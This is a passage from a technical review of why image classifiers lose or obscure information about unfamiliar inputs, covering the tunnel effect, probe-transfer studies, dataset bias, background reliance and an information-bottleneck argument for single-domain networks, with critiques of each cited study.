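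These results show that information becomes harder to read in the tunnel, but they do not show that the tunnel destroys it. Numerical rank ignores any direction whose variance is less than a thousandth of the largest (a standard deviation below about 3% of the largest). 32-bit arithmetic easily preserves variation that small, but the probes may have had trouble finding it because they trained for only 30 passes and their listed settings don't include rescaling the features. Rescaling every direction to equal variance before training the probes would help distinguish faint information from missing information.

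The ResNet-34 provides some evidence that the information survives. The accuracy of its OOD probes declines in the tunnel, then jumps at layer 29. The information that the earlier probes failed to recover must still have been present at those depths, either in the features they were trained on or in a skip connection. When Masarczyk and colleagues removed the skip connections, the jump in rank disappeared and OOD accuracy fell more severely.

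An invertible network, such as the i-RevNet described earlier, would allow a cleaner test. If OOD probes became less accurate in successive layers up to the last convolutional layer, it could only be because the information had become harder to read.

### What makes the tunnel stronger or weaker

Not all deep networks have a tunnel. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained 64 networks, including vision transformers, under many different conditions. They trained most of them on ImageNet-100 (100 of the ImageNet categories) and the rest on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They then probed every layer of each network with eight OOD datasets, using 8,604 probes in total.

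Their main measure is the share of OOD accuracy that the network retains,

$$r = 100 \times \frac{a_p}{a_m},$$

where $a_m$ is the probe's accuracy at the best layer and $a_p$ is its accuracy at the penultimate layer. For example, a 17-layer variant of VGG trained on 32-pixel pictures retained only 28% of its accuracy on a dataset of flowers. The probe identified 15% of the flowers correctly at the penultimate layer, compared with about 54% at the best layer. When the same architecture learned from 224-pixel pictures with random cropping and flipping, the penultimate figure was 64% and the best about 77%.

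In the 17-layer network trained on small pictures, OOD accuracy began to fall at layer 9, but the probe for the training categories did not reach 95% of its final accuracy until layer 14. Between those layers, the training categories were still becoming easier to read while unfamiliar ones became harder. Masarczyk and colleagues define the tunnel by accuracy on the training categories, so their definition leaves out these layers.

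Harun and colleagues estimated each variable's influence in two ways. First, they fitted a regression model that predicts the retained share from eight variables, and used a method called SHAP to divide each prediction among those variables. The model explained 62% of the variation in the retained share. The number of training categories had the greatest influence, and augmentation (random cropping and flipping) had the second-greatest positive influence. Whether the network was convolutional or a transformer mattered least.

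Second, they compared matched pairs of experiments. They measured the size of each difference with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random result from one group exceeds one from the other, minus the chance of the reverse. The table gives its absolute value, which is 0 when neither group tends to be higher and 1 when the groups do not overlap.

| Change | Comparison | OOD accuracy retained | Cliff's delta |
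|---|---|---|---|
| More training categories | CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | 35.8% to 73.4% | 0.76 |
| More parameters per training picture | 11-layer VGG variant to ResNet-34 | 87.2% to 62.8% | 0.68 |
| More layers | 11-layer to 17-layer VGG variant | 89.2% to 69.4% | 0.54 |
| Pooling in the first two stages | Without to with | 84.4% to 64.9% | 0.53 |
| Augmentation | Without to with | 64.3% to 78.4% | 0.37 |
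| Larger filter in the first layer | 17-layer VGG variant to ResNet-18 | 76.7% to 66.7% | 0.31 |
| Higher resolution | 32 to 224 pixels | about 69% to 78% | 0.20 |

Some of these comparisons change several things at once. ResNet-34 has more parameters per training picture than the 11-layer network, but it is also deeper and has residual connections and a larger first filter. This may be why the number of parameters looks so important in the table but matters little in the regression.

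The effect of the number of categories is better established. Harun and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 ImageNet-100 pictures divided among 10, 50 or 100 categories, and the tunnel became much weaker as the number of categories rose. Varying the number of pictures per category from 100 to 700, with 100 categories throughout, had relatively little effect. The lack of a clear transition in Uematsu and colleagues' CIFAR-100 networks therefore seems more likely to come from the number of categories than from the smaller number of pictures in each.

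Resolution has a less consistent effect. The figures in the table are averages over three architectures. In one of them, a small vision transformer trained without augmentation, the retained share fell from 92% to 55% at the higher resolution.

The retained share measures only how much accuracy is lost after the best layer, so it can be high even if the features at that layer were not very informative. Another small transformer, trained on 32-pixel pictures without augmentation, retained 95% of its best OOD accuracy, but its average accuracy at the penultimate layer was only 32%. The 17-layer network trained on 224-pixel pictures without augmentation retained only 64% but reached 35%.

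Of the 64 networks, 39 retained less than 80% of their OOD accuracy on average, and 4 retained at least 95%. An 11-layer network without early pooling, trained with augmentation on 32-pixel pictures, retained 99%. In that network, information about the tested categories that was readable at the best layer was still almost fully readable near the output, which rules out a large loss of this information in either the first or the second sense.

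Harun and colleagues also examined eight widely used networks pretrained on the thousand categories of ImageNet. Most had no tunnel, and two versions of ResNet-50 had a weak one. Odonnat and colleagues found a decline in pretrained transformers, but mainly for pictures unlike the pretraining data. Most of the OOD datasets here contain ordinary photographs of objects, animals or plants, so they may have been too similar to the pretraining data to show such a decline.

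### Replacing the last layer

A probe on the penultimate layer acts as a new last layer. If it works much better than the network's own output, the original last layer did not use some of the information available to it. If a probe on an earlier layer works even better, the layers in between have made some information harder to read or destroyed it.

To separate these losses, Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 categories and then on the other five. Accuracy on the first five, measured with their original last layer, fell from 92.0% to 50.8%. Restoring the tunnel from before the second round of training, while keeping the later extractor, gave 50.7%. Retraining only the last layer raised this to 56.1%. A new classifier attached directly to the later extractor reached 74.4%.

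The new last layer recovered about 5 of the 41 percentage points lost by using information that the old last layer had not. Skipping the tunnel recovered another 18, so a linear classifier could read that information before the tunnel but not after it. Neither method recovered the remaining 18 points, and a linear classifier cannot show whether that information was missing or only in a form it could not read. However, the experiment tests forgotten categories, and the extractor may have kept traces of them that it would not have for categories it had never seen.

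Another part of the experiment shows that what passes through the tunnel depends on how the extractor arranges the features. The original extractor followed by the later tunnel still classified the first five categories with 92.5% accuracy, even though the tunnel had most recently been trained on the other five. This fits Uematsu and colleagues' account, but the later tunnel was the original tunnel after further training, so it had also learned from the first five categories.

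Harun and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ResNet-18 and two sets of fifty ImageNet-100 categories, and got the opposite result. Swapping in the later tunnel reduced accuracy on the first set from 64.0% to 37.6% with 32-pixel pictures, and from 74.4% to 54.3% with 224-pixel pictures. Fine-tuning also recovered more accuracy when the original tunnel was kept, reaching 51.4% with it and 45.6% without it on the 32-pixel pictures.

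The recovery figures in the two papers may not measure the same thing. Harun and colleagues describe fine-tuning the extractor, with or without the tunnel, so the earlier layers may also have changed. If they did, the figures measure how well the network relearns the first categories rather than how much its frozen features had retained. The swapping results are easier to compare, and they suggest that the late layers are more specific to their categories when the number of categories is large.

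Masarczyk and colleagues recommend reading the features at the entrance to the tunnel when the data may be unfamiliar, and note that other practitioners had already found that intermediate layers can transfer better than the penultimate one. This advice suits networks like their VGG-19, but in a network without a tunnel, a probe gains little or nothing from using an earlier layer.

### Predicting poor transfer from familiar pictures

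If compression makes new categories harder to read, signs of this should be visible in the features of familiar pictures. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* by training many networks on CIFAR-10 with different architectures, optimisers, learning rates and weight decay. All the networks scored above 99% on the training pictures and between 88% and 95% on the test pictures. The researchers then trained probes on the penultimate layer to recognise categories from CIFAR-100 or ImageNet.

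Their two main measures treat the features of each familiar category as a cloud of points. The effective dimension $D_{\text{eff}}$ describes how many dimensions of the clouds matter for separating the categories. The utility $\Psi_{\text{eff}}$ lies between 0 and 1 and approaches 0 if the clouds collapse to single points. Together with the effective radius $R_{\text{eff}}$, which describes how far each cloud spreads relative to its centre, they determine

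$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P\, D_{\text{eff}}}{\Psi_{\text{eff}}\left(1 + R_{\text{eff}}^{-2}\right)},$$

where $P$ is the number of categories. $N_{\text{crit}}$ is the smallest number of dimensions at which a random projection of the features still leaves the categories linearly separable at least half the time. With everything else fixed, halving the effective dimension halves this number, so lower dimension makes familiar categories easier to separate.

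Networks with a lower effective dimension and lower utility on CIFAR-10 tended to have less accurate probes for new categories. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 predicted this transfer only weakly and inconsistently. Numerical rank, the measure from the tunnel experiments, predicted it well in most settings but not all. High dimension is not sufficient for good transfer, since untrained networks also have it and generalise poorly.

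Chou and colleagues then compared the two sets of trained weights that the software library PyTorch offers for some ImageNet networks. The newer set always has the higher ImageNet accuracy. In one large convolutional network, RegNet X 16GF, the newer weights raise ImageNet accuracy from 80.1% to 82.7% but lower the effective dimension from 10.5 to 8.8. The accuracy of a probe that identifies aircraft models also falls, from 41.8% to 28.0%.

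The paper lists 14 architectures for which the two measures agreed on which set of weights would transfer better. Across nine datasets per architecture, these predictions were right in 92 of 126 cases, or 73%. The paper compares this with 37% for choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy, but that figure appears to cover all 20 architectures in the study, since it equals 67 out of 180. Always choosing the older weights is a stronger baseline, and would have been right in 85 of the 126 cases, or 67%. For 13 of the 14 architectures, the measures also predicted that the older weights would transfer better. The measures did worst on the largest vision transformer, with one correct prediction out of nine.

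The CIFAR-10 results are therefore the better evidence, though they are correlations. They concern readability, the second sense of loss, because every outcome is a linear probe's accuracy. They also apply only to new categories. For corrupted pictures of familiar categories, where Chou and colleagues used the network's own labels, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor.

### Moving a probe to unfamiliar scenes

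All these image experiments train a new probe on the OOD pictures, so they do not show whether a decoder trained on familiar data could use the information. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2026) compares decoders trained on OOD data with decoders trained on familiar data in Pi0, a vision-language-action model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements.

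The researchers trained Pi0 on simulated tasks one after another, mixing in examples from earlier tasks. It remained good at the earlier tasks in familiar scenes but not in altered ones, such as those with a new camera angle, different lighting or a different starting position for the robot. On tasks of placing objects in a basket, the average success rate just after learning a task was 91% in familiar scenes and 64% in altered ones. As Pi0 learned further tasks, its success rate in the altered scenes fell by an average of 48 percentage points.

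To find out what the features still contained, Ruiz and colleagues trained linear regressors to predict the positions of the robot's hand and of the object it had to move. They tested three combinations:

- a probe trained and tested in familiar scenes
- the same kind of probe trained in familiar scenes and tested in altered ones
- a probe trained and tested in altered scenes

Each probe's score is $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average position, and negative for anything worse than that guess.

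The probe trained in familiar scenes and tested in altered ones did worst of the three in 96.6% of comparisons for the hand's position and 92.9% for the object's. For the object, its median $R^2$ was −1.32 on features that combine vision and language, and −3.33 on features from the part of the model that generates movements. Probes trained in the altered scenes did better in most cases, but usually did not match the results in familiar scenes. The object's position is a better test than the hand's, because the model receives information about the robot's own state as input.

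Ruiz and colleagues conclude that much of the information remains in the features for altered scenes, but in a form that a probe trained on familiar scenes cannot use. The success of the new probes shows that the information is present. It also makes the third sense of loss plausible, since the rest of the model also learned from familiar scenes and may fail to use what the features still contain. But the model does not produce movements with a linear probe, so a probe's failure does not show that the model fails for the same reason. Because the new probes did not recover all the information, some may also be lost in the first or second sense.

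A constant error in the predictions could explain the very low scores of the transferred probes. If a probe tracked every change in an object's position perfectly, but all its predictions were shifted by 1.5 standard deviations of that position, its $R^2$ would be −1.25 even though no information was missing. A difference in dataset bias between the familiar and altered scenes would produce this kind of error. The probes also used ordinary least squares with no penalty on large weights, so they may have relied on directions that hardly vary in familiar scenes but change unpredictably in altered ones.

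Subtracting the average features of each set of scenes before transferring the probe would show how much of the failure comes from a constant shift. The experiment also needs repeating, since it covers only one model and one training run. It tests known tasks in altered scenes, so it cannot show whether the features of new categories are misaligned in the same way.

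## Which wrong labels unfamiliar inputs receive

A constant shift in the features of unfamiliar inputs could determine which labels a classifier gives them. The same shift may have misled the transferred probes of Ruiz and colleagues. Uematsu and colleagues end their account with dataset bias determining the labels, so that pictures from one collection mostly get labels from a few categories. Counting the labels would show whether this happens, but other causes could produce the same counts.

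### Dataset bias in the category scores

Let $\mu_D$ be the mean of a collection's features at some layer, which is how Uematsu and colleagues characterise its dataset bias. The effect of $\mu_D$ on the label is easiest to see at the last layer, where $W$ is the weight matrix and $b$ holds the bias parameters. The category scores of a picture with features $x$ are

$$o(x) = b + W\mu_D + W(x-\mu_D).$$

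The term $b$ is the same for every input, $W\mu_D$ is the same only for pictures in the collection, and $W(x-\mu_D)$ varies from picture to picture and averages to zero over the collection. According to the account, $W\mu_D$ usually determines which category scores highest when the collection is unfamiliar.

The bias parameters of earlier layers also contribute to $\mu_D$, which complicates this split. Comparing several collections helps show what is specific to one of them. The mean affects the label only if $W\mu_D$ gives some categories higher scores than others, so showing that $\mu_D$ differs from zero is not enough, since this is true of almost any collection after ReLU.

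"Dataset bias" also has an older meaning, a skew in how people collected a dataset. If most cars in a training set face sideways, for example, a network may fail to recognise cars from the front. Kang and colleagues cite a well-known paper on this kind of bias, Torralba and Efros's *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), among work on how networks fail on unfamiliar data. In this report, dataset bias means a vector that depends on both the dataset and the network, and even a carefully balanced dataset has one.

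### How uneven the labels are

Uematsu and colleagues recorded the share of each dataset that their CIFAR-10 networks assigned to each of the ten categories. They summarised the shares by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the ten shares divided by their mean. The coefficient is 0 if every category receives a tenth of the pictures and 3 if one category receives them all. If half the pictures go to one category and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine, it is 1.33.

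The table gives the range of median values across the four architectures, along with two simple patterns that would produce the same values.

| Pictures | Coefficient of variation | Share of the top category, if the other nine were equal | Number of categories, if the network used only some of them and used those equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (test) | 0.01 | 10% | 10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.50–0.52 | 25–26% | about 8 |
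| SVHN | 1.32–1.45 | 50–54% | 3.2–3.6 |
| MNIST | 1.40–1.58 | 52–57% | 2.9–3.4 |

The labels given to unfamiliar pictures are far more uneven than chance would produce, since labelling 10,000 pictures at random would give a coefficient of about 0.03. The unevenness also doesn't come from an imbalance in the training data, where all ten categories are equally common. The values for SVHN and MNIST are too close, and vary too much between training runs, to tell which is more uneven.

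Bias parameters would send every unfamiliar collection to the same category, but the coefficient does not show which categories the network favours, so it cannot distinguish this explanation from dataset bias. Uematsu and colleagues also plotted the shares by category and describe the imbalance as dependent on the dataset, which is evidence for dataset bias over bias parameters. The imbalance was similar across architectures, so it is unlikely to be specific to one network design.

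### Reversion to the average answer

Kang and colleagues found that as inputs became less familiar, neural networks' outputs tended to approach the optimal constant solution, which is the best single output to give regardless of the input. They trained networks on eight datasets, including photographs of objects, skin lesions and faces as well as written product reviews, and tested them on similar data that had been altered or came from different sources.

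To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it from the training data. They used the average probability that this classifier assigned to the correct source, which is 0.5 when the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 when they are perfectly distinguishable. For networks that output category probabilities, they measured the distance from the constant solution by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence,

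$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_j p_j(x_i)\log\frac{p_j(x_i)}{q_j},$$

where $p_j(x_i)$ is the probability that the network gives category $j$ for input $x_i$, and $q_j$ is that category's share of the training data. With ten equally common categories, an even prediction is at distance 0. A prediction of 99% for one category, with the rest split equally, is at distance 2.2, whichever category it favours. Confident predictions for different categories therefore cannot cancel out and look like caution.

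For a classifier with balanced categories, the drift could just be the scores shrinking, because equal scores give equal probabilities. Networks that predict both a value and its variance are a better test. Their constant solution has a high variance, and the predicted variance rose as the inputs became less familiar, which shrinking outputs would not explain.

Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to the constants that remain once the signal from the input has faded. They set the features at a late layer to zero and computed the output of the remaining layers. In both an ordinary classifier and a network trained to predict rewards, this output was close to the constant solution. Proposition 4.2, discussed earlier, partly explains this in a simplified network.

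The evidence from product reviews is weaker than the rest. To make the shift larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could have moved the outputs closer to the constant solution. Kang and colleagues also note that the distance from the constant solution is informative only when the test sets contain a similar mix of true labels. The adversarial digits and noisy faces described earlier are exceptions to the drift toward that solution.

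*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution* (2024) reports that when some training categories had more pictures than others, several detection methods tended to mistake OOD pictures for the most common categories. Reverting to the constant solution would produce this pattern, because that solution gives the most common category the highest probability. Networks may also assign unfamiliar pictures to common categories because those categories have more varied training examples. Neither explanation applies to the uneven labels from the CIFAR-10 networks, which were trained on the same number of pictures from each category.

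### Choosing to abstain

The constant solution depends on what the network learns to predict, and Kang and colleagues used this to make networks more cautious. They set up a task in which a correct label earns 1 point, a wrong label loses 4 and abstaining earns 0. A network learned to predict the points for each option, and the system then chose the option with the highest prediction. With ten equally common categories, always choosing the same category earns an average of

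$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$$

points. A network that reverts to this solution therefore predicts −3.5 for every category and 0 for abstaining, so the system abstains.

In tests on CIFAR-10 and three other image datasets, the system abstained more often as the pictures became less familiar, and its advantage over ordinary classifiers grew. On familiar pictures, it performed about as well as ordinary classifiers.

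The ordinary classifiers almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the right answer in their training data. This makes them an easy baseline to beat. With these rewards, guessing beats abstaining on average only when the chance of being right is above 80%, so a fairer baseline would abstain whenever the highest probability fell below 0.8. Kang and colleagues did include a version of this rule, but they adjusted its probabilities using unfamiliar data and treated it as an upper bound. They do not claim that predicting rewards is the best way to decide when to abstain.

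The experiment also gives a rough idea of how much influence the input retains. To prevent abstention, the information that survives from a picture must raise the predicted reward of some category from −3.5 to above 0. In many heavily altered pictures, too little survived to do this. But the pictures showed known categories, so the result may not carry over to a collection such as SVHN, which has a different dataset bias.

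Reverting to an average can be unsafe. When a network predicts a single number, such as a person's age, nothing in its output shows that the answer is a default. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that a plausible mid-range constant arouses less suspicion than a prediction that visibly diverges.

### The same label with low confidence

The label depends only on which score is highest, however small its lead. The labels can therefore be very uneven, as Uematsu and colleagues found, even when the probabilities become more even, as Kang and colleagues found.

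Suppose that every picture in an unfamiliar collection gets a score of 0.2 for "ship" and 0 for the other nine categories. The probability of "ship" is then

$$\frac{e^{0.2}}{e^{0.2}+9} \approx 0.12,$$

and each of the others gets about 0.098. The distance from the constant solution is only 0.002, but the network labels every picture a ship, and the coefficient of variation is 3, the highest possible value. A weak dataset bias is therefore enough to explain lopsided labels.

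The lead of 0.2 in the example is too small to explain high confidence. For a probability of 90%, the leading score would have to be 4.4 above the other nine, a lead 22 times as large. Uematsu and colleagues suggest that attention to dataset bias "could be a key factor contributing to the overconfident prediction" of OOD inputs, but the coefficient of variation does not show whether dataset bias produces a lead of that size.

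The top score can lead by a wide margin even when the network suppresses unfamiliar inputs. Suppose it leads each of the others by 12 for familiar pictures and by 5 for unfamiliar ones. The corresponding probabilities are 99.99% and 94%. The lead is less than half as large for the unfamiliar pictures, and the probability separates them perfectly from the familiar ones, but the network is still overconfident about them.

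Detection results cannot show how confident a network is on unfamiliar inputs, because AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, not their size. In the VGG-13 networks of Uematsu and colleagues, the highest softmax probability detected out-of-distribution pictures with a median AUROC of 0.886 for CIFAR-100, 0.944 for SVHN and 0.927 for MNIST. Because the last layer is linear, the average scores of a collection equal $b + W\mu_D$, the scores of its mean feature vector. Applying softmax to these average scores would show how confident the network would be based only on the dataset bias and its own bias parameters, but the paper does not report this calculation.

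*NECO* (2023) gives a reason to expect a small lead. It builds on neural collapse, in which features late in training tend to cluster tightly around their category's mean and the last layer's weights line up with those means. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, the mean feature vector of CIFAR-100 or SVHN became closer to perpendicular to the category means as training went on. If that vector were exactly perpendicular to all of them, and the weights lined up perfectly, $W\mu_D$ would be zero and dataset bias could not favour any category.

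Real networks only approximate this. Suppose a network with ten categories gives a familiar picture a score of 12 for its own category and 0 for the rest. Suppose also that the mean of an unfamiliar collection has the same length, but a cosine similarity of 0.1 with one category's weights and 0 with the others. That category then scores 1.2 and gets a probability of 27%, which is enough to decide the label if little else about the inputs survives, but does not make the network overconfident. *NECO* averages the absolute value of the cosine over all categories, so a low average can still include one large cosine. An average of 0.05 over ten categories could mean a cosine of 0.5 with one and 0 with the other nine. That category would score 6 and get a probability of 98%.

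### Resemblance to a training category

Lopsided labels can also arise when the network uses plenty of detail from each picture. CIFAR-100 contains buses and wolves, which look like the trucks and dogs of CIFAR-10, so "truck" and "dog" are about the best labels a network trained on CIFAR-10 can give them.

If a collection is half buses and half wolves, and the network labels every bus a truck and every wolf a dog, only two of the ten categories receive any pictures. The coefficient of variation is then 2, higher than any value in the table, even though the labels still separate the buses from the wolves. The coefficient therefore cannot be used to distinguish a network that has lost the content of unfamiliar pictures from one that has put them in the nearest available categories.

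Comparing the assigned labels with the inputs' true categories would show whether the network had lost all detail about individual inputs or kept some of it. If all of it had been lost, handwritten ones and eights would be spread over the CIFAR-10 categories in the same proportions. Some information about the digit would have reached the output if the network labelled most ones as aeroplanes and most eights as frogs. Uematsu and colleagues report the share of each label for each dataset as a whole, but not for each true category. Resemblance to the training categories seems likely to explain much of the imbalance in the labels given to CIFAR-100 images. It is a less obvious explanation for digits, though a digit may still share strokes or colours with some training category.

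### Reliance on backgrounds

A network may also base its label on a background that often appeared with one category in training. Ming, Yin and Li (2022), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures that showed most waterbirds over water and most landbirds over land. When given scenes of water and land as OOD inputs, the networks labelled an average of 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds.

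A hair-colour classifier made a similar mistake. In its training data, 82.9% of the people with grey hair were men. The classifier labelled 86.5% of bald men as grey-haired.

The networks often made these mistakes with high confidence. Ming and colleagues tested networks trained with 70% of each kind of bird on its usual background. They set a threshold on the highest softmax probability so that 95% of familiar pictures passed. About 75% of the water and land scenes also passed, compared with 48% of pictures that contained neither birds nor the training backgrounds. High confidence here seems to depend on a cue that training had tied to a label, rather than on whatever the pictures share.

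They also varied how strongly the background predicted the bird. When the background predicted nothing, 60% of the water and land scenes passed a similar threshold based on the energy score. When it matched the bird 90% of the time, 74% passed. This increase is only suggestive, because results varied by about 12 percentage points between training runs.

Background reliance overlaps with dataset bias. The water common to the water scenes presumably contributes to their mean features, and it affects the label because it lies along a direction that the network preserves. But the network processes each picture separately, without access to the mean of a collection, so dataset bias can influence a label only through something present in the individual picture.

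The apparent imbalance therefore depends on which pictures count as one dataset. For the water scenes alone, the two label shares are 94% and 6%, and the coefficient of variation is 0.88. Adding an equal number of land scenes would change the shares to about 57% and 43% and lower the coefficient to 0.13, even though the network would rely on the background just as much.

In *Do Deep Neural Networks Always Perform Better When Eating More Data?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) changed the training pictures to test the influence of backgrounds. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise ten kinds of animal, each photographed in several settings, then tested it on the same animals in settings where it had not seen them. Its wrong labels for dogs in water were concentrated in a few categories, and the three most common were all animals that had appeared in water or in a river during training.

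The researchers then replaced the training pictures of animals in water with pictures of the same animals in other settings. After retraining, the errors for dogs in water were spread more evenly. Removing pictures of caged animals had the same effect on errors for animals in cages. When the researchers added pictures of caged monkeys to the training set, the network began to mistake other caged animals for monkeys.

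Yang and colleagues predicted how the errors would change and then changed the training data, so their result is stronger evidence about the cause of a wrong label than the label shares from Uematsu and colleagues. However, it concerns known animals in unfamiliar settings, not new categories. Heat maps of the image regions behind each decision suggest that the network often responded to the dog even when the water led to the wrong label. The network may therefore have kept information about the animal but given more weight to the background, which would not be a loss in either of the first two senses.

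### Rangoli and microscopy pictures

Classifiers do not always assign unfamiliar pictures to just a few categories. In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) gave two ImageNet classifiers 100 microscopy pictures and 100 pictures of rangoli, a decorative South Asian art with geometric and floral patterns. Neither subject is an ImageNet category.

| Network | Most common label, rangoli | Most common label, microscopy |
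|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 22% | 15% |
| MobileNetV2 | 14% | 12% |

The five most common labels together covered 37% to 63% of the unfamiliar pictures, compared with 89% to 99% of pictures of cats, dogs and cars. Part of this gap arises because the researchers merged the many ImageNet breeds and car types into broader groups for the familiar pictures but had no similar grouping for the unfamiliar ones.

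The labels are scattered but not random. The most common label covered between 12 and 22 pictures out of 100, whereas random choice among a thousand categories would usually give it only two. Something that many of the pictures share makes certain labels more likely, although it does not determine the label for most of them.

Uematsu and colleagues limit their account to networks with fairly few categories, so these results do not contradict it, but they suggest that its last step applies poorly to ImageNet classifiers. ImageNet has a thousand categories, and dataset bias may give many of them almost the same score. Small differences between pictures would then be enough to change the label.

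The features of unfamiliar pictures also varied more. Ponde and colleagues scaled each picture's penultimate-layer features to sum to one and compared them with the average pattern for its subject. Rangoli and microscopy pictures differed more from their averages than pictures of cats, dogs and cars did from theirs. If dataset bias dominated the features of unfamiliar pictures, those features would probably stay close to their average. The scaling removes differences in overall strength, so the result does not show whether the features were weak. The researchers call their findings indicative rather than conclusive because they tested so few pictures and subjects.

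### Subtracting the dataset's mean

We could test this directly by removing the dataset bias and checking whether the labels change. In the earlier three-coordinate example, both unfamiliar inputs scored 3 for category A and 0 for category B, which gave A a probability of 95%. Subtracting the two inputs' mean leaves both with scores of 0 and 0, so each category gets 50%.

In a real network, subtracting the mean alone could create feature values that the later layers never received in training. It would be safer to replace the mean of the unfamiliar collection with the mean of the familiar data:

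$$x' = x - \mu_D + \mu_{\text{ID}}.$$

The remaining layers would then process $x'$ as usual. If dataset bias causes the pile-up, the coefficient of variation should fall sharply. If it also causes overconfidence, the highest probability should fall too.

The test cannot separate dataset bias from a resemblance common to the whole collection. In the collection of buses and wolves, suppose that buses score 4 for "truck" and 0 for "dog", and that wolves score the reverse. The average is 2 for each label. After subtraction, buses score 2 for "truck" and −2 for "dog", and wolves again score the reverse, so every label stays the same. But if the collection contained only buses, subtracting the mean would remove everything they share, including their resemblance to trucks.

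At the last layer, some evening out is almost automatic, because the subtraction gives the unfamiliar collection the same average scores as the familiar data. The test would be more informative at earlier layers, with a vector of the same length in a random direction as a control. Swapping the means of two unfamiliar collections would be a further check. If SVHN pictures with the mean of MNIST were concentrated in the categories that MNIST pictures usually receive, the cause would have to be the difference between the two means rather than bias parameters that affect both collections alike.

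Uematsu and colleagues do not report such a test. Running it just after the transition layer would also test their claim about lost detail. If the claim is right, the labels should no longer depend on which digit a picture shows once the mean is replaced. If ones and eights still tended to receive different labels, some of their individual detail would have survived the transition, and the classifier would be using it.

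## Changing the training data: classifiers trained on a single domain

Replacing a dataset's mean changes the features of an already trained network, whereas changing the training data can show whether training determines what information a network keeps about unfamiliar inputs. The simplest case is a classifier trained on images from a single domain, such as microscope slides of colon tissue. Because every training image is a slide, recognising slides never helps the network choose between tissue types. Training therefore does not reward keeping the information that distinguishes a slide from a photograph of a street.

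Many practical classifiers are trained on a single domain, and detection methods that work well on varied photographs may not suit them. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) tested 24 methods on 14 medical datasets of tissue slides, endoscopy images and brain scans. It concluded that a method chosen for its results on natural images would probably be suboptimal on medical ones.

### An argument from compression

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, argue that a network trained on one domain must lose all information about the domain. They split an input $x$ into class features $x_y$, which determine its label $y$, and domain features $x_d$, which determine its domain $d$. The two parts are independent, so knowing one says nothing about the other. They then assume that training chooses the features $z$ to minimise

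$$\mathcal{L} = I(x;z) - \beta I(z;y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $\beta$ sets the balance between the terms. This objective, called the information bottleneck, rewards a network for discarding information about the input and for keeping information about the label. According to the theorem, any features that minimise it while keeping all the information about the label satisfy $I(x_d;z)=0$.

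The proof compares representations by their entropy $H(z)$, roughly the number of bits needed to record the features. In a network without randomness, $I(x;z)$ equals $H(z)$. All features that keep the full label information have the same $I(z;y)$, so only $H(z)$ is left to minimise. Its smallest possible value is $H(y)$, and features that reach it contain only the label. Since the label depends only on $x_y$, these features carry no information about $x_d$.

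This is far more compression than the conclusion needs. With six equally common tissue types, the optimal features would hold about 2.6 bits per image. They would lose the domain and every difference between two slides of the same tissue. A network trained on many domains would also keep only the label, so full compression does not explain why single-domain networks should be worse at detection. Yang and colleagues argue that domain cues in varied datasets also indicate the class, but fully compressed features would keep only the label, not the cues used to determine it.

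### Does ordinary training meet the assumptions?

The proof lists five assumptions in addition to the objective.

| Assumption | In an ordinary classifier |
|---|---|
| The input fully determines the features | True after training, if the network uses no randomness |
| The features depend on the label only through the input | True for new images |
| The features keep all the information about the label | At best approximately true |
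| The input consists of independent class and domain features | Doubtful, since texture can identify both a tissue type and a tissue slide |
| Class features determine the label, and domain features the domain, which is constant in training | Plausible for clean datasets, but not when labels are ambiguous |
| Training minimises the information-bottleneck objective | False in general |

The biggest problem is that the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, penalises a low probability for the correct category but has no term for $I(x;z)$. Weight decay penalises large weights, not information. The i-RevNet described earlier classified ImageNet well while keeping the whole input up to its last convolutional layer. Yang and colleagues accept that real networks may not compress fully, though they also call the collapse inevitable. The low-rank bias discussed earlier makes partial compression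 plausible, but it doesn't imply zero information.

Even if a network met every assumption, the theorem would describe only its behaviour on training data. Suppose the third coordinate of the earlier example layer is the domain feature, and its value is 0 in every training image. A constant carries no information, so $I(x_d;z)=0$ whatever the layer does with it. A multiplier of 0.05 would shrink an unfamiliar value of 3.6 to 0.18, while a multiplier of 500 would raise it to 1,800, which any detector would flag. If the domain feature varies a little in training, as the shade of a stain might, zero information still does not determine how the network treats values outside that range.

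For partial compression, Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality, which relates information to errors. Suppose half the test images come from the training domain, and a detector that sees only the features guesses which ones, with error rate $e$. Then

$$I(d;z) \ge 1 - H_b(e), \qquad H_b(e) = -e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e).$$

A detection error rate of 2.5% means the features hold at least 0.83 bits of information about the domain. An error rate of 29% guarantees only 0.13 bits, but the features could still hold the full bit, so poor detection does not prove that the information is missing. Yang and colleagues at one point treat poor detection as a sign of low information, but later acknowledge that they did not measure the information and that a detector may use it inefficiently. The information about the domain in the test features also differs from the quantity in the theorem, because the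 domain varies in the test data and is constant in training.

### Tests on single-domain datasets

The experiments used eleven datasets, including tissue slides, satellite images, diseased leaves and playing cards. For each dataset, the researchers trained classifiers on about two thirds of the categories and held out the rest as unfamiliar inputs from the same domain. Inputs from other domains came from eight datasets, including MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays. The researchers repeated the experiments with five different choices of held-out categories.

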